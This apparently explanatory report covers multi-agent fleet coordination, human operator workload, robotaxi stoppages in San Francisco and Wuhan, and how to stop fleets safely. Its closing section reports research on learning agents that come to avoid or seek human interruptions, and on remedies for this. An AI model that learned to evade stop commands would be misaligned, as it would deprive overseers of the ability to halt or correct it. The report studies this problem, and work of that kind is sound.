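
| Who decides, and what they see | Complexity class | Time needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
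| One planner that sees the whole state | P-complete | Grows as a power of the problem's size |
| One planner that sees part of the state | PSPACE-complete | Exponential for known exact methods |
| Two or more agents, each with its own partial view | NEXP-complete | More than any power of the problem's size, and very probably more than exponential |

Of the three results, only the one for several agents was new. It holds even when the agents' combined observations reveal the whole state, so the difficulty comes from dividing the information among the agents, not just from missing information.

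An earlier version by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman gives the example of two robots that push a box together and would lose time by communicating. Suppose each robot has two possible actions, and its sensor gives one of two readings after every step. A five-step plan must specify an action for each of the 31 sequences of readings that a robot might have received before a step. This gives 2³¹ plans per robot and about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs of plans. The planner cannot choose the robots' plans separately, because one robot's best action depends on how the other responds to readings that the first never sees.

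A strong argument for a central channel is that if the agents can share everything they observe immediately and without penalty, the problem becomes that of one fully informed planner. Bernstein and colleagues mention an efficient method for agents that share their information at every step. In another method, for agents that share only every K steps, the number of states in the calculation grows doubly exponentially with K. A slow or unreliable channel can therefore make planning much harder as well as delay the agents' responses.

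The result favours central control less than it may seem to. The planner's time grows moderately with the size of the tables, but the tables may be enormous because they have to cover every joint state of the group. The comparison also concerns optimal plans in the worst case, whereas a company may accept a plan that is good but not optimal, and many real problems are easier than the worst case.

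Developers of learning agents often combine the two arrangements through *centralised training with decentralised execution*. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) calls this the most common kind of method for groups that learn by trial and error. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), training usually takes place in a simulator because a simulator can supply information that the agents will not have during execution.

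In a typical method, robot i chooses its action a_i from its own observation o_i, using a policy π_i(a_i | o_i). A separate network, the *critic*, receives the full state s and every robot's action, and learns to estimate the reward that will follow, Q(s, a₁, …, a_N). The training program uses these estimates to adjust each robot's policy. After training, the developers remove the critic, and each robot acts on its own observations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several versions, including COMA, which evaluates a robot's action by comparing the group's estimated reward with what it would have been if only that robot had acted differently.

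The critic helps because only a program that sees all the robots involved can judge what each one did. A robot that waits at a crossing may have done the right thing even if another robot then causes a jam. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) notes that the method depends on central infrastructure during training, which may be impossible where privacy matters. This training produces a policy but doesn't limit what the group will do with it, so a company still has to test the policy or add barrier functions.

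### Forecasting Amazon's warehouses

Amazon's DeepFleet project is a useful test of prediction because its four models learn from records of a real fleet. The most accurate, the robot-centric model, learns to assign a high probability to what a robot did next, given its recent moves and surroundings. To forecast a minute ahead, it predicts a move for every robot, updates their positions and repeats. A simple program makes each robot reserve the places it will cross and wait if another robot has already reserved one. The computation grows in proportion to the number of robots.

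The four models performed very differently on the held-out floors:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Average position error (metres) | Error in share of time lost to congestion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Robot-centric: each robot and its neighbours | 97 | 8.7 | 3.4% |
| Graph-floor: the floor as a network of places | 13 | 10.8 | 14.2% |
| Robot-floor: each robot with the entire floor | 840 | 16.1 | 9.6% |
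| Image-floor: the floor as a series of pictures | 900 | 25.0 | 186.6% |

Amazon measures congestion by comparing the robots' travel time with the time they would need if they could pass through each other. The largest model performed worst, and its predictions often had robots jumping across the floor from one second to the next. The graph-floor model came fairly close to the best position error with less than a seventh of the parameters. The robot-floor model predicted the timing of loading and unloading best. The models also had different amounts of training data, so the table compares their designs only roughly.

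*DeepFleet* reports average errors over seven days of traffic but not the largest errors. A warehouse manager may care most about rare deadlocks, which hardly affect an average. The paper also does not compare its models with a conventional traffic simulator, so it does not show how much learning improves the predictions.

A company with a new fleet could not easily copy the method, because the best model trained on about 5 million robot-hours of data. A fleet of 500 robots would need more than a year of non-stop work to produce that much. Amazon also wants to use its models to improve its dispatch software, but they learned how robots move under the present version. Once the software changes, the robots will move differently, and the forecasts may become less accurate until Amazon trains the models on new records.

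### Choosing a method

The table includes three methods from other parts of the subject: the rank and energy tests for steering, queueing models for human operators' workload, and error-spread models for groups of language-model agents.

| Question | Method | Main condition | Cost as the group grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| What share of the group will be in each state? | Mean-field model | Many interchangeable agents, with shared shocks known | Does not grow |
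| Could the group get into a forbidden state? | Reachable set | Correct equations and limits on disturbances | Exponential on a full grid, much less with approximations |
| Which commands are safe right now? | Barrier function | Accurate positions and a permitted command that the agent can carry out | Depends on the number of neighbours if each agent calculates its own |
| How often does the group fail? | Repeated simulation or testing | Independent runs under the conditions of use | Same number of runs, but each takes longer |
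| What is the best plan? | Decision theory | Known probabilities and rewards | Exponential in general, and harder still if agents have separate views |
| Where will the agents be in a minute? | Learned forecast, such as DeepFleet | Much past data and unchanged behaviour | In proportion to the number of agents for the best DeepFleet model |
| Can the inputs steer every agent, and with how much effort? | Rank and energy tests | A linear model with known links | Moderate, but rounding errors increase |
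| Will the operators keep up with requests for help? | Queueing model | Known rates of requests and answers | Small |
| How far will one agent's mistake travel? | Error-spread model | Known chances of passing a mistake on | Depends on the network |

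## Can human operators keep up with a large fleet?

A delivery robot that gets stuck asks a person for help, and its company wants each of these people to look after as many robots as possible. The usual estimate of how many one person can serve is the *fan-out*:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

*Neglect time* is how long a robot works well enough without attention, and *interaction time* is how long a person then spends on it. If each robot works alone for 19 minutes and then needs one minute of help, a person can help 19 others before the first one needs it again, so the fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate, is 20.

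Measured values are often much lower. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olson and Wood tested people with simulated search robots and found little benefit beyond about eight robots per person. *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 2.30 in a search-and-rescue task for a robot that could plan for itself and 1.66 for one that could not. The first robot would therefore take up about 43 per cent of a person's time, and the second about 60 per cent. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) describes an experiment with four control systems in which the more autonomous robots lost less performance when their user neglected them. Fan-out therefore depends heavily on the robot and the job. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to define one manageable swarm size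 for all cases.

### When every robot asks at once

The formula assumes that the robots take turns. With 20 robots and a fan-out of 20, the person keeps up only if each robot needs help just as the previous one drives off. If the neglect and interaction times vary randomly, following exponential distributions with the same averages, a robot waits an average of about 3 minutes for one minute of help, according to a standard queueing formula. If snow stops all 20 robots at once, the average wait is 9.5 minutes and the last robot waits 19 minutes.

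Spare capacity handles random requests much better than events that stop many robots at once. If the company gives each person only 10 robots, the average wait for random requests falls to about 40 seconds. But when snow stops all 10, the last one still waits 9 minutes.

A sudden increase in the number of drones may also make people less accurate. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 online participants seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared during each clip, and the participants had to name its colour. Changes of two or four drones from one clip to the next had little consistent effect on accuracy. Participants did worse when the number rose by eight than when it stayed the same, and some described large increases as stressful. The experiment is weak evidence about harder work, such as solving a robot's problem, because the samples were small and software could usually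 detect a lost drone.

### When it is better to wait

Leaving a swarm alone for a while may help it, because it needs time to settle after one instruction before it is ready for another. Researchers call this *neglect benevolence*. For example, an operator might turn a swarm north by instructing a few robots at its edge, which the others then copy. If the operator changes the order to east while half the swarm is still turning, the two halves may drift apart.

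Finding the best moment to intervene is difficult, because it requires calculating how long the swarm would take to settle after an instruction given at each possible time. The survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) suggests estimating that moment from the time since the last instruction, how accurately the swarm is heading in the ordered direction and how well it is holding together.

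A broadcast shortens the wait, as it did on the ring road, so an operator who can broadcast has less reason to delay. Neglect benevolence also does not apply to a robot that has stopped in the road to wait for an answer.

### One commander and about 100 robots

Field evidence on one person commanding many robots comes from OFFSET, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on one team's final exercise, in a mock town at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the drones and ground robots in a model of the town. To have a building searched, the commander selected it and a tactic. A central dispatcher could then choose suitable robots nearby, and each robot planned its own route. Plans prepared before the mission could start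 many such tactics with one signal. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* compares this to a quarterback choosing a play.

Fan-out hardly applies when one command directs many robots at once, because it is based on the time a person spends on each robot. One OFFSET order was meant to assign nearly 60 robots at once.

The team estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3 per cent) reached the overload threshold, and the longest continuous overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. This was better than earlier research had suggested. Adams told IEEE Spectrum that in older studies, workload rose with the number of ground robots, and performance often fell.

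The timing of the overload suggests that the number of robots was not the main cause. The longest period of overload came on 17 November, when the mobile network kept failing and the team had switched to just 30 simulated vehicles. The day before, the team tried to launch all 91 real robots at once for visiting officials. The robots blocked each other, and 16 per cent of the estimates in the first 35 minutes were in the overload range. The share fell to about 5 per cent afterwards, even though the team added 30 simulated vehicles.

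Both commanders found it tiring to pick robots one by one. One had to do this when the dispatcher would otherwise have mixed real and simulated drones, because launching a real drone by mistake could have endangered people in the launch area. The same commander described "flying blind" when position reports arrived at least half a minute late.

The evidence that one person is enough to command a swarm is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Only two people served as commanders, and both had helped develop the system. The team could not measure visual workload, which is probably a large part of the work of watching a swarm, so it used a value from a model of a person supervising one large drone. The swarms of more than 100 vehicles included simulated ones, which never got blocked.

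The commander also had help from people who changed batteries, watched for danger and passed on instructions from the team leader. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team with five roles, including an operator who gave the swarm its tactics and a "health engineer" who monitored the network and individual robots. One trained person can probably direct about 100 robots for a few hours, but keeping them running takes several more people.

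### The San Francisco blackout

The commander in OFFSET chose when to give most orders, but a robotaxi company needs enough people to respond whenever its cars send requests for help. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, calls this work *remote assistance*. Its assistants advise the car on the safest action but do not drive it, and the car then normally proceeds by itself, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

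Waymo's cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go, then waits for a reply. On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark.

Waymo (2026) gave its account of that day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 PM, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, though not necessarily at the same time. The company detected the first dark traffic signals at about noon and says its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 PM, the cars began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual, and answers took longer. Some cars stood at junctions while they waited. At about 5:55 PM, Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up efforts to park its cars or recall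 them to the depot.

Some cars may have started having trouble earlier. Gaslamp reports that a resident complained to the city about a Waymo stopped at an unlit traffic light at about 2:30 PM.

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of 120 seconds or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96 per cent of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, at most 63, staff or others retrieved the car, sometimes from a parking place outside the flow of traffic. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports 63 cars stopped in intersections. The two figures may describe the same cars, in which case some of the 63 were not blocking an intersection.

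Waymo objects to using the 1,593 stops as a measure of its effect on traffic, because not all of them happened at dark signals. Some may have had other causes, such as erratic drivers, a congested merge or a stationary vehicle ahead. Waymo also says that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help. These are fair objections, but Waymo's filing does not include the number of stops at dark signals or how long the stops lasted, although the regulator had asked about their duration.

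### An illustrative queue

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for its entire fleet. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars at the time of the blackout, according to Cyprus Mail, or about 36 per assistant. This may be enough on an ordinary day, when most cars rarely request help.

In a hypothetical blackout, all 829 cars are driving in the affected area at once. Each car meets a dark signal after every 3 minutes of driving and always asks for confirmation. All 70 assistants serve only these cars, and each answer takes 1 minute.

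The fan-out is 3/1 + 1 = 4, so 70 assistants can keep up with only 280 cars. At first the cars send about 276 requests per minute (829/3), while the assistants can answer 70. As the queue grows, fewer cars are driving and sending new requests. The system settles when new requests fall to 70 per minute. Each car then gets an answer about every 11.8 minutes (829/70). It spends 3 of those minutes driving and 1 being served, so it waits for nearly 8. At any moment about 210 cars are driving, 70 are being served and 549 are waiting.

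If the cars ask at only some of the dark signals, the result changes quickly:

| Share of dark signals at which a car asks | Requests per minute at first | Lasting wait for each request | Fewest assistants needed to keep up |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 276 | 7.8 minutes | 208 |
| One half | 138 | 4.8 minutes | 119 |
| One third | 92 | 1.8 minutes | 83 |
| One quarter | 69 | No lasting backlog | 64 |

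When cars send requests in fewer than roughly one in four encounters, queues may still form by chance, but they clear. Doubling the staff to 140 while every car kept sending requests would leave a wait of about 2 minutes. Reducing requests can therefore do more than hiring staff.

The real day must have differed from this example. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the week of the blackout, Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and only "occasionally" asked for confirmation. If the cars had asked at one signal in four and each answer had taken a minute, 70 assistants could have handled 280 crossings per minute, or 7,000 in 25 minutes. A backlog that lasted most of an hour therefore suggests that answers took longer than a minute, that many assistants were busy with other cities, or that the cars asked more often than the post implies.

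### Lost signals and blocked cars

A competing explanation, reported by CBS News, is that the cars lost contact with Waymo when 5G mobile service failed. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS that the cars could have pulled over without mobile service but that regulators had required a 5G connection. If the cars did lose contact, extra assistants would not have helped, because the cars could not have reached them.

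A complete loss of service does not fit Waymo's account, because requests that never arrived could not have overwhelmed the assistants. Some cars may have lost contact while others joined the queue, but neither the filing nor the blog post mentions lost connections. The overload Waymo describes seems the more likely main cause, although the evidence for it comes mostly from the company itself.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggested two further possibilities, which he labelled as speculation. He wondered whether the cars had rejected the advice they received. He also suspected poor management of the queue, a problem he had seen elsewhere in the industry. Pictures from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If car A is stuck behind car B, answering car A first achieves nothing, and car A may have to send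 another request later. A program that used data from the whole fleet could put car B first, but one that treats each car separately could make the delays much longer than the staff shortage alone would.

City officials also struggled to reach Waymo that evening and, according to CBS News, made contact only after Mayor Daniel Lurie called personally. GSMinfo, summarising a Fast Company investigation, reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the line, and that one robotaxi delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. In its filing, Waymo declined to speculate about the effect on emergency services and mentioned two cars that first responders had moved by hand. At the hearing, the company accepted full responsibility for the communication failures.

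### Waymo's remedies and the Fourth of July

Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more information and reduces the number of requests. The example suggests that this is the right approach, because it reduces the surge itself. It also uses the central channel well, since one message can spare the assistants thousands of identical questions. However, someone has to mark the area correctly, and the message has to reach the cars before any loss of mobile service.

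The company has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. On 20 December, it suspended service nearly an hour after the surge began. In the example, more than half of the queue forms within three minutes, so an alert would have to lead to action almost immediately. Most of the benefit would be lost if managers first had to discuss whether to suspend service.

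Other changes should help the city more directly. According to World Journal's *停電應變失靈 Waymo認車隊停擺1600次*, Waymo has improved its internal procedure for cars that must move in an emergency. It also keeps incident managers on standby during large events, as it did for the Super Bowl in February 2026. The remedies in the filing do not include more remote assistants. GSMinfo now puts the fleet at more than 4,000 cars. If about 70 assistants are still on duty at a time, each serves about 57 cars instead of 36. That need not be worse if the cars now request help less often, but it leaves less capacity for a surge in requests.

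Robotaxis stalled again in 2026, in Wuhan in March and in San Francisco on 4 July. More than 100,000 people had come for the fireworks in San Francisco, and Waymo cars contributed to severe gridlock. Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary that, according to reports, the manual overrides for public safety workers "did not work as designed". ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes the letter and Waymo's reply that it has successfully supported some of the city's biggest events.

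*Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports that Waymo cars in San Francisco's recent traffic jams had stalled, run out of battery power and needed towing. It is unclear whether requests also overwhelmed the assistants on 4 July, but marking an area as blacked out does not help a car that has an empty battery or is surrounded by a crowd. The city's transport and fire officials had already reported dozens of standstills before the state approved the expansion of robotaxi services, according to Fortune (2025).

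### Should regulators set staffing levels?

According to Cyprus Mail, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues that the federal government should regulate remote operations and make sure companies have backup for a catastrophic failure. She and Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, want companies to meet additional permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size. Koopman would require companies to prove they can handle an earthquake. After the blackout, California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it was drafting rules on the safety, accountability and responsiveness of remote drivers.

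In July 2026, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders and backing up intersections. Lurie wants state standards that require working overrides and proof that the cars can cope with large incidents.

Some of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. Senator Ed Markey argues that hostile actors could more easily take over an operation based abroad and gain "driver-like control" of thousands of vehicles, according to Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*. "Driver-like control" seems to overstate the assistants' power, since they can advise a car but not drive it, though bad advice to many cars at once could still cause harm.

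A fixed number of assistants per car would be a poor rule. One assistant for 36 cars may be more than enough on a normal day, but the illustrative blackout requires one for every four cars. If a company employed enough assistants for a blackout all year, most of them would usually be idle. The permit conditions that Cummings and Koopman propose are better because they address large failures. A regulator could ask a company to simulate a blackout with its real number of assistants and show how long the cars would wait for help.

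Waymo opposes a required response time for customer support, which talks to passengers and is separate from remote assistance. It argues that staffing and response times will change as its fleet grows and its cars need less human help. The argument also has some force for remote assistance, since cars that need less help require fewer assistants. But a limit on how long a car may block a junction while waiting for a response would still let the company choose between hiring more assistants, reducing requests and taking cars off the road earlier.

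## Can a coordinated fleet be stopped safely?

Stopping a fleet has four stages. A person or program must notice the problem (*detection*) and choose to stop the agents (*decision*). The command must then reach every agent (*delivery*), and each agent must carry it out (*execution*), which for a road vehicle means stopping somewhere harmless. Delivery may take a fraction of a second, but the other stages are usually slower.

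Suppose that 1,000 warehouse robots each take one action per second and that a faulty update makes them put packages in the wrong places. If it takes 30 seconds to detect the fault, 20 to decide to stop the robots, 2 to deliver the command and 8 to carry it out, the robots complete up to 60,000 actions before they stop. A network ten times as fast would prevent 1,800 of these actions, while an alarm that halved the detection time would prevent 15,000.

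A program that stopped the robots without human approval would prevent nearly 20,000, but it would also act on false alarms. If it checks the fleet once a minute and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks, it will stop a healthy fleet about five times a year.

### Agents that miss the command

If each of 10,000 agents obeys a stop command with probability 99.9 per cent, independently of the others, an average of 10 agents will keep running. The chance that all of them stop is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Even a 50 per cent chance of stopping them all would require each agent to obey with probability 99.993 per cent.

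Repeating the command helps if agents miss it at random. Only one agent in a million would miss two commands in a row, so the chance that all 10,000 stop rises to 99 per cent. Repeating "stop" is also harmless, because an agent that has already stopped stays where it is, whereas an agent that receives "reverse two metres" twice may hit something. But repetition has no effect on an agent with a broken receiver or a program that ignores the command. If one agent in 10,000 has such a fault, about one agent in the fleet will keep running however often the controller repeats the command.

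To find out which agents are still running, the controller can ask each one for an *acknowledgement*, a message confirming that it has stopped. Suppose the network loses a tenth of the messages in each direction. After the first command, 9,000 of the 10,000 agents stop, but the network loses 900 of their acknowledgements. The controller then has 1,900 agents unaccounted for, although only 1,000 are running. If it repeats the command to the agents that have not answered, typically two or three are unaccounted for after five rounds, and there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least one agent is still running. The company can send someone to check those two or three. Agents should send the acknowledgement after they have stopped, because an agent that acknowledges the command on receipt may still fail to carry it out.

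No exchange of messages over an unreliable channel can guarantee that two parties act together. Computer scientists call this the *two generals problem*. Two generals can win only if both attack, but the enemy may capture any messenger between them. General A proposes to attack at dawn but wants a reply before committing. General B replies but cannot tell whether the reply arrived, so B wants a confirmation, and A then has the same doubt about the confirmation.

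To prove that no number of messages is enough, suppose that some exchange did guarantee a joint attack, and take the shortest one. The enemy may capture the last messenger. The general who sent that messenger cannot tell whether the message arrived, and so attacks either way. The other general must therefore also attack either way. But then a shorter exchange without the last message would have worked, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the shortest.

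Stopping a fleet is usually easier than making robots act together, because each robot can stop without knowing whether the others have. Before a person walks into a warehouse aisle, the controller needs one acknowledgement from each robot there, but the robots do not need to know that it arrived. Stopping is harder for two robots carrying a long panel, because they must put it down together. Repeated radio messages can make it very rare for only one robot to lower its end, but cannot rule this out. With sensors that detect the panel moving, the robots would not need messages to coordinate.

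### When the signal disappears

If the central channel fails, the agents follow their fail-safe default. If that default is to stop, an outage stops many of them at once. Letting them continue keeps the roads clear, but nobody can recall them remotely if they are doing something harmful.

If agents are designed to stop when they lose their connection, the designer must also decide how long they wait before treating it as lost. Suppose a controller sends each of 1,000 cars a signal every second and the network loses 1 per cent of the signals at random. If a car stopped after one missing signal, about ten cars would stop every second. If it stopped after three in a row, one car would stop about every 17 minutes, and if it stopped after five, one would stop about every four months. Real networks lose signals in clusters, for instance in tunnels, so cars need longer limits than they would if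 losses were random.

However, a longer limit does not prevent a mass stoppage when the server itself fails. If the limit is a minute instead of five seconds, all 1,000 cars still stop at the same time, but at 50 km/h each first drives more than 800 metres without supervision.

A car could use that minute to take the next exit, pull over to the kerb, or finish its trip and park. This requires maps and driving software that work without the centre, and enough parking for the whole fleet at once.

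A default that is best for one agent may be bad when many agents follow it at once. 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태…자율주행 산업의 위기인가, 다음 단계의 시작인가*, a Korean newspaper article, discusses a stoppage of robotaxis in Wuhan, China. It reports the view of the technology site 36Kr and Chinese local media that a safety stop can be right for a single car but becomes a hazard to a city's traffic when dozens of cars stop together.

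### The Wuhan stoppage

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 PM on 31 March 2026 that driverless taxis were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. They had not pulled over, according to The Next Web (2026), and some had stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides.

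At least 100 cars stopped, according to a traffic officer in a video cited by The Standard. Other press accounts put the number at 80 to 100 or at about 200. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts Apollo Go's Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 driverless cars, so even the highest count is less than a fifth of the fleet. It is unclear how many cars were driving at the time, so those that stopped could be nearly all of the cars on the road or only some of them.

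*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose robotaxi stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. His journey of about 20 minutes took nearly two hours. He called customer service repeatedly, but no one answered. He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the heavy traffic. After about half an hour, the car played a recorded message attributing the stop to a "network issue". It left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded. Apollo Go offered him two free rides and two 20-yuan vouchers.

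Another passenger's car stopped after turning a corner, and its screen displayed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, according to The Republic. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) adds that the passenger pressed the SOS button after ten minutes and was connected to customer service within seconds. The passenger then got out and walked away. A third person's car cut off several SOS calls, and it took more than 20 calls to the official hotline to reach anyone, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a Chinese news report. Baidu's helplines seem to have had the same trouble as Waymo's assistants in the San Francisco blackout, because both had to handle many stranded cars at once.

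The police reported no injuries. Some collisions probably happened, but there is no official count. Wang describes online videos of Apollo Go cars that other vehicles had hit from behind, and several other outlets also report collisions, but Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026) says there were no accidents.

On 1 April, Apollo Go's customer service confirmed that it had suspended the service throughout Wuhan. Wang quotes customer service as saying that operations had already resumed, but later reports contradict this. Regulators responded by halting new licences, so no robotaxi company in China could add cars to its fleet, start a new trial or expand to another city, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Baidu's competitors kept running their existing services.

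The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reports that an industry-wide safety review ended in late June and that regulators began issuing licences again in some cities. Residents noticed Apollo Go cars on Wuhan's streets from early July, some with safety drivers. In August passengers could again order rides in a few outlying districts, where roads are simpler and less busy than in the centre. FintecDaily reports that users in one of these districts, Caidian, could place orders but waited a long time without any car accepting them.

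### One official finding and two explanations

Within hours of the stoppage, the police published a preliminary finding that a "system failure" had probably caused it, according to Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026). This is the only official finding, and "system failure" could mean a fault in the cars, in Baidu's servers or in the network between them. On 2 April a city transport official said the authorities would publish the results of their investigation. Five months later, Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily.

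The most common explanation in the press is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (凤凰网, 2026) states, without giving a source, that this triggered a "minimal risk strategy", which made each car stop where it was. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication breakdown was more likely than a fault in the driving software because so many cars stopped at once. This inference is reasonable, but a software fault shared by all the cars could also stop many of them together if they met its trigger at the same time. The recorded message about a network issue is also weak evidence, since a company may play the same message for many kinds of fault.

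Carscoops (2026) reports a different explanation from an unnamed source, who claimed that Baidu's engineers had commanded the cars to stop and collect data on the spot. Nobody has confirmed this claim. If it is true, the central channel was working and delivered a harmful order, so a better default for lost connections would not have helped. Baidu would have needed a check on the order itself, such as a rule that no car may stop in a lane of moving traffic unless it is in danger.

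The passengers' accounts are inconclusive. One passenger reached customer service through the car within seconds, and Lu's car moved off the carriageway after the SOS system responded, so some cars had a working connection at some point during the stoppage. But the SOS calls may have used different servers from the driving system, or the connection may have come back by then.

Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) argues that centralised cloud systems make robotaxis especially vulnerable to mass shutdowns and that companies lack a clear plan for these shutdowns. Both explanations of the stoppage fit this argument. However, Baidu could have kept its central servers and still avoided most of the harm if the cars had been able to park by themselves. Zhu also thought the cars should have pulled over.

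### Rules for lost connections and for clearing an area

China has drafted a mandatory national safety standard for automated driving systems. The version for final approval was completed on 16 June 2026, according to a July article by 凤凰网. Under the draft, if the connection is unstable or remote assistance fails, the car's own system must carry out a reasonable control strategy and may not leave the problem to remote assistants. In late July, Beijing was still working on its rules for highly automated driving, according to The Straits Times.

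A car that brakes to a halt in the middle lane is also carrying out a strategy of its own, so the rule will do little unless regulators define "reasonable" to exclude such stops when the car could have reached a safer place. They could test whether cars comply by disconnecting a group of them on a busy road and recording where each one ends up. Testing a single car would not show whether there is enough room for all of them.

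California has a rule for the opposite case, when the channel works and the authorities want the cars to move. Under Assembly Bill 1777, enacted in 2024, an emergency official can send a robotaxi company a message marking out an area. Within two minutes of receiving it, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The law set this duty to begin on 1 July 2026, three days before Waymo cars contributed to the gridlock at San Francisco's fireworks.

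Even if the order goes out within two minutes, the cars may still take a long time to leave. If 200 cars have to leave through one junction that lets through 20 per minute, the last car gets out after ten minutes. An area-clearance rule also needs a good default for cars that lose contact, because the order cannot reach them.

### Agents that learn from being stopped

Agents that learn by trial and error may come to avoid interruptions, because an interruption changes the reward they receive. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) studies this problem for a single agent. In its example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside, and fetching brings a larger reward. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it inside. The robot may learn from this that going outside brings little reward and stay indoors even in dry weather.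 An agent could also learn to seek interruptions, for instance if people always take an interrupted robot to its charger and the robot is rewarded for a full battery.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if, in the long run, it learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions. Whether an agent has this property depends on how it updates its estimates. Two common learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value of an action from the reward r that follows it and the value Q of what comes next. Leaving out the discount for later rewards, they move each estimate towards

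Q-learning: r + (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: r + (value of the next action actually taken)

Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 for taking the main street and 8 for taking a back street. On half of its main-street trips, an operator stops it halfway and it earns nothing. With Sarsa, the main street's estimated value falls to 5, so the robot switches to the back street, where nobody stops it. With Q-learning, the estimate stays at 10 because the best action at the halfway point is still to keep going, which is worth 10, so the robot keeps using the main street.

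Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa can be made so with a simple change. The proof requires that the agent can try every action often enough. If an operator interrupted every attempt at an action, the agent could never learn that action's value. The result covers only what an agent learns from interruptions. It does not guarantee that the agent will receive a particular stop command or obey it.

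In a group, an agent can also learn from the interruptions of other agents. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) show that the single-agent definition of safe interruptibility does not extend naturally to this case. They propose a definition for groups and apply it to *joint action learners*, which observe what the other agents do and take it into account, and *independent learners*, which treat the other agents as part of the environment.

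For example, suppose robot 2 comes to a crossing where it may meet robot 1. If robot 2 enters, it earns 10 when robot 1 stands still and loses 20 when robot 1 moves. Waiting earns 6. Robot 1 normally moves half the time, so entering is worth −5 on average and robot 2 should wait. Now suppose an operator interrupts robot 1 in 80 per cent of these encounters, so that it stands still in 90 per cent of them. The average value of entering rises to 7, and robot 2, as an independent learner, learns to drive straight through. When the operator stops interrupting robot 1, the two robots collide in half of their encounters.

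A joint action learner would keep separate estimates for "robot 1 moves" and "robot 1 stands still", and the interruptions would not change either estimate. El Mhamdi and colleagues give conditions under which joint action learners are safely interruptible and show that the same conditions are not enough for independent learners. They also prove that independent learners are safely interruptible if they can detect interruptions and discard the observations affected by them. In the example, robot 2 would learn only from the 20 per cent of encounters without an interruption and would continue to wait.

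A central channel makes this remedy easier, because the controller can tell every robot which of the others it has interrupted. A company that trains one shared policy on records from the whole fleet has a stronger reason to mark interruptions in those records, because otherwise a few robots that people often stop could change the behaviour of all of them. This problem can arise whenever the company trains a new version of the policy, but not while the fleet runs on a fixed one.

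### Designs for stopping

Engineers have several ways to make a stop more reliable, and each covers a different failure:

| Design | Works if the central channel is dead? | What it protects against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
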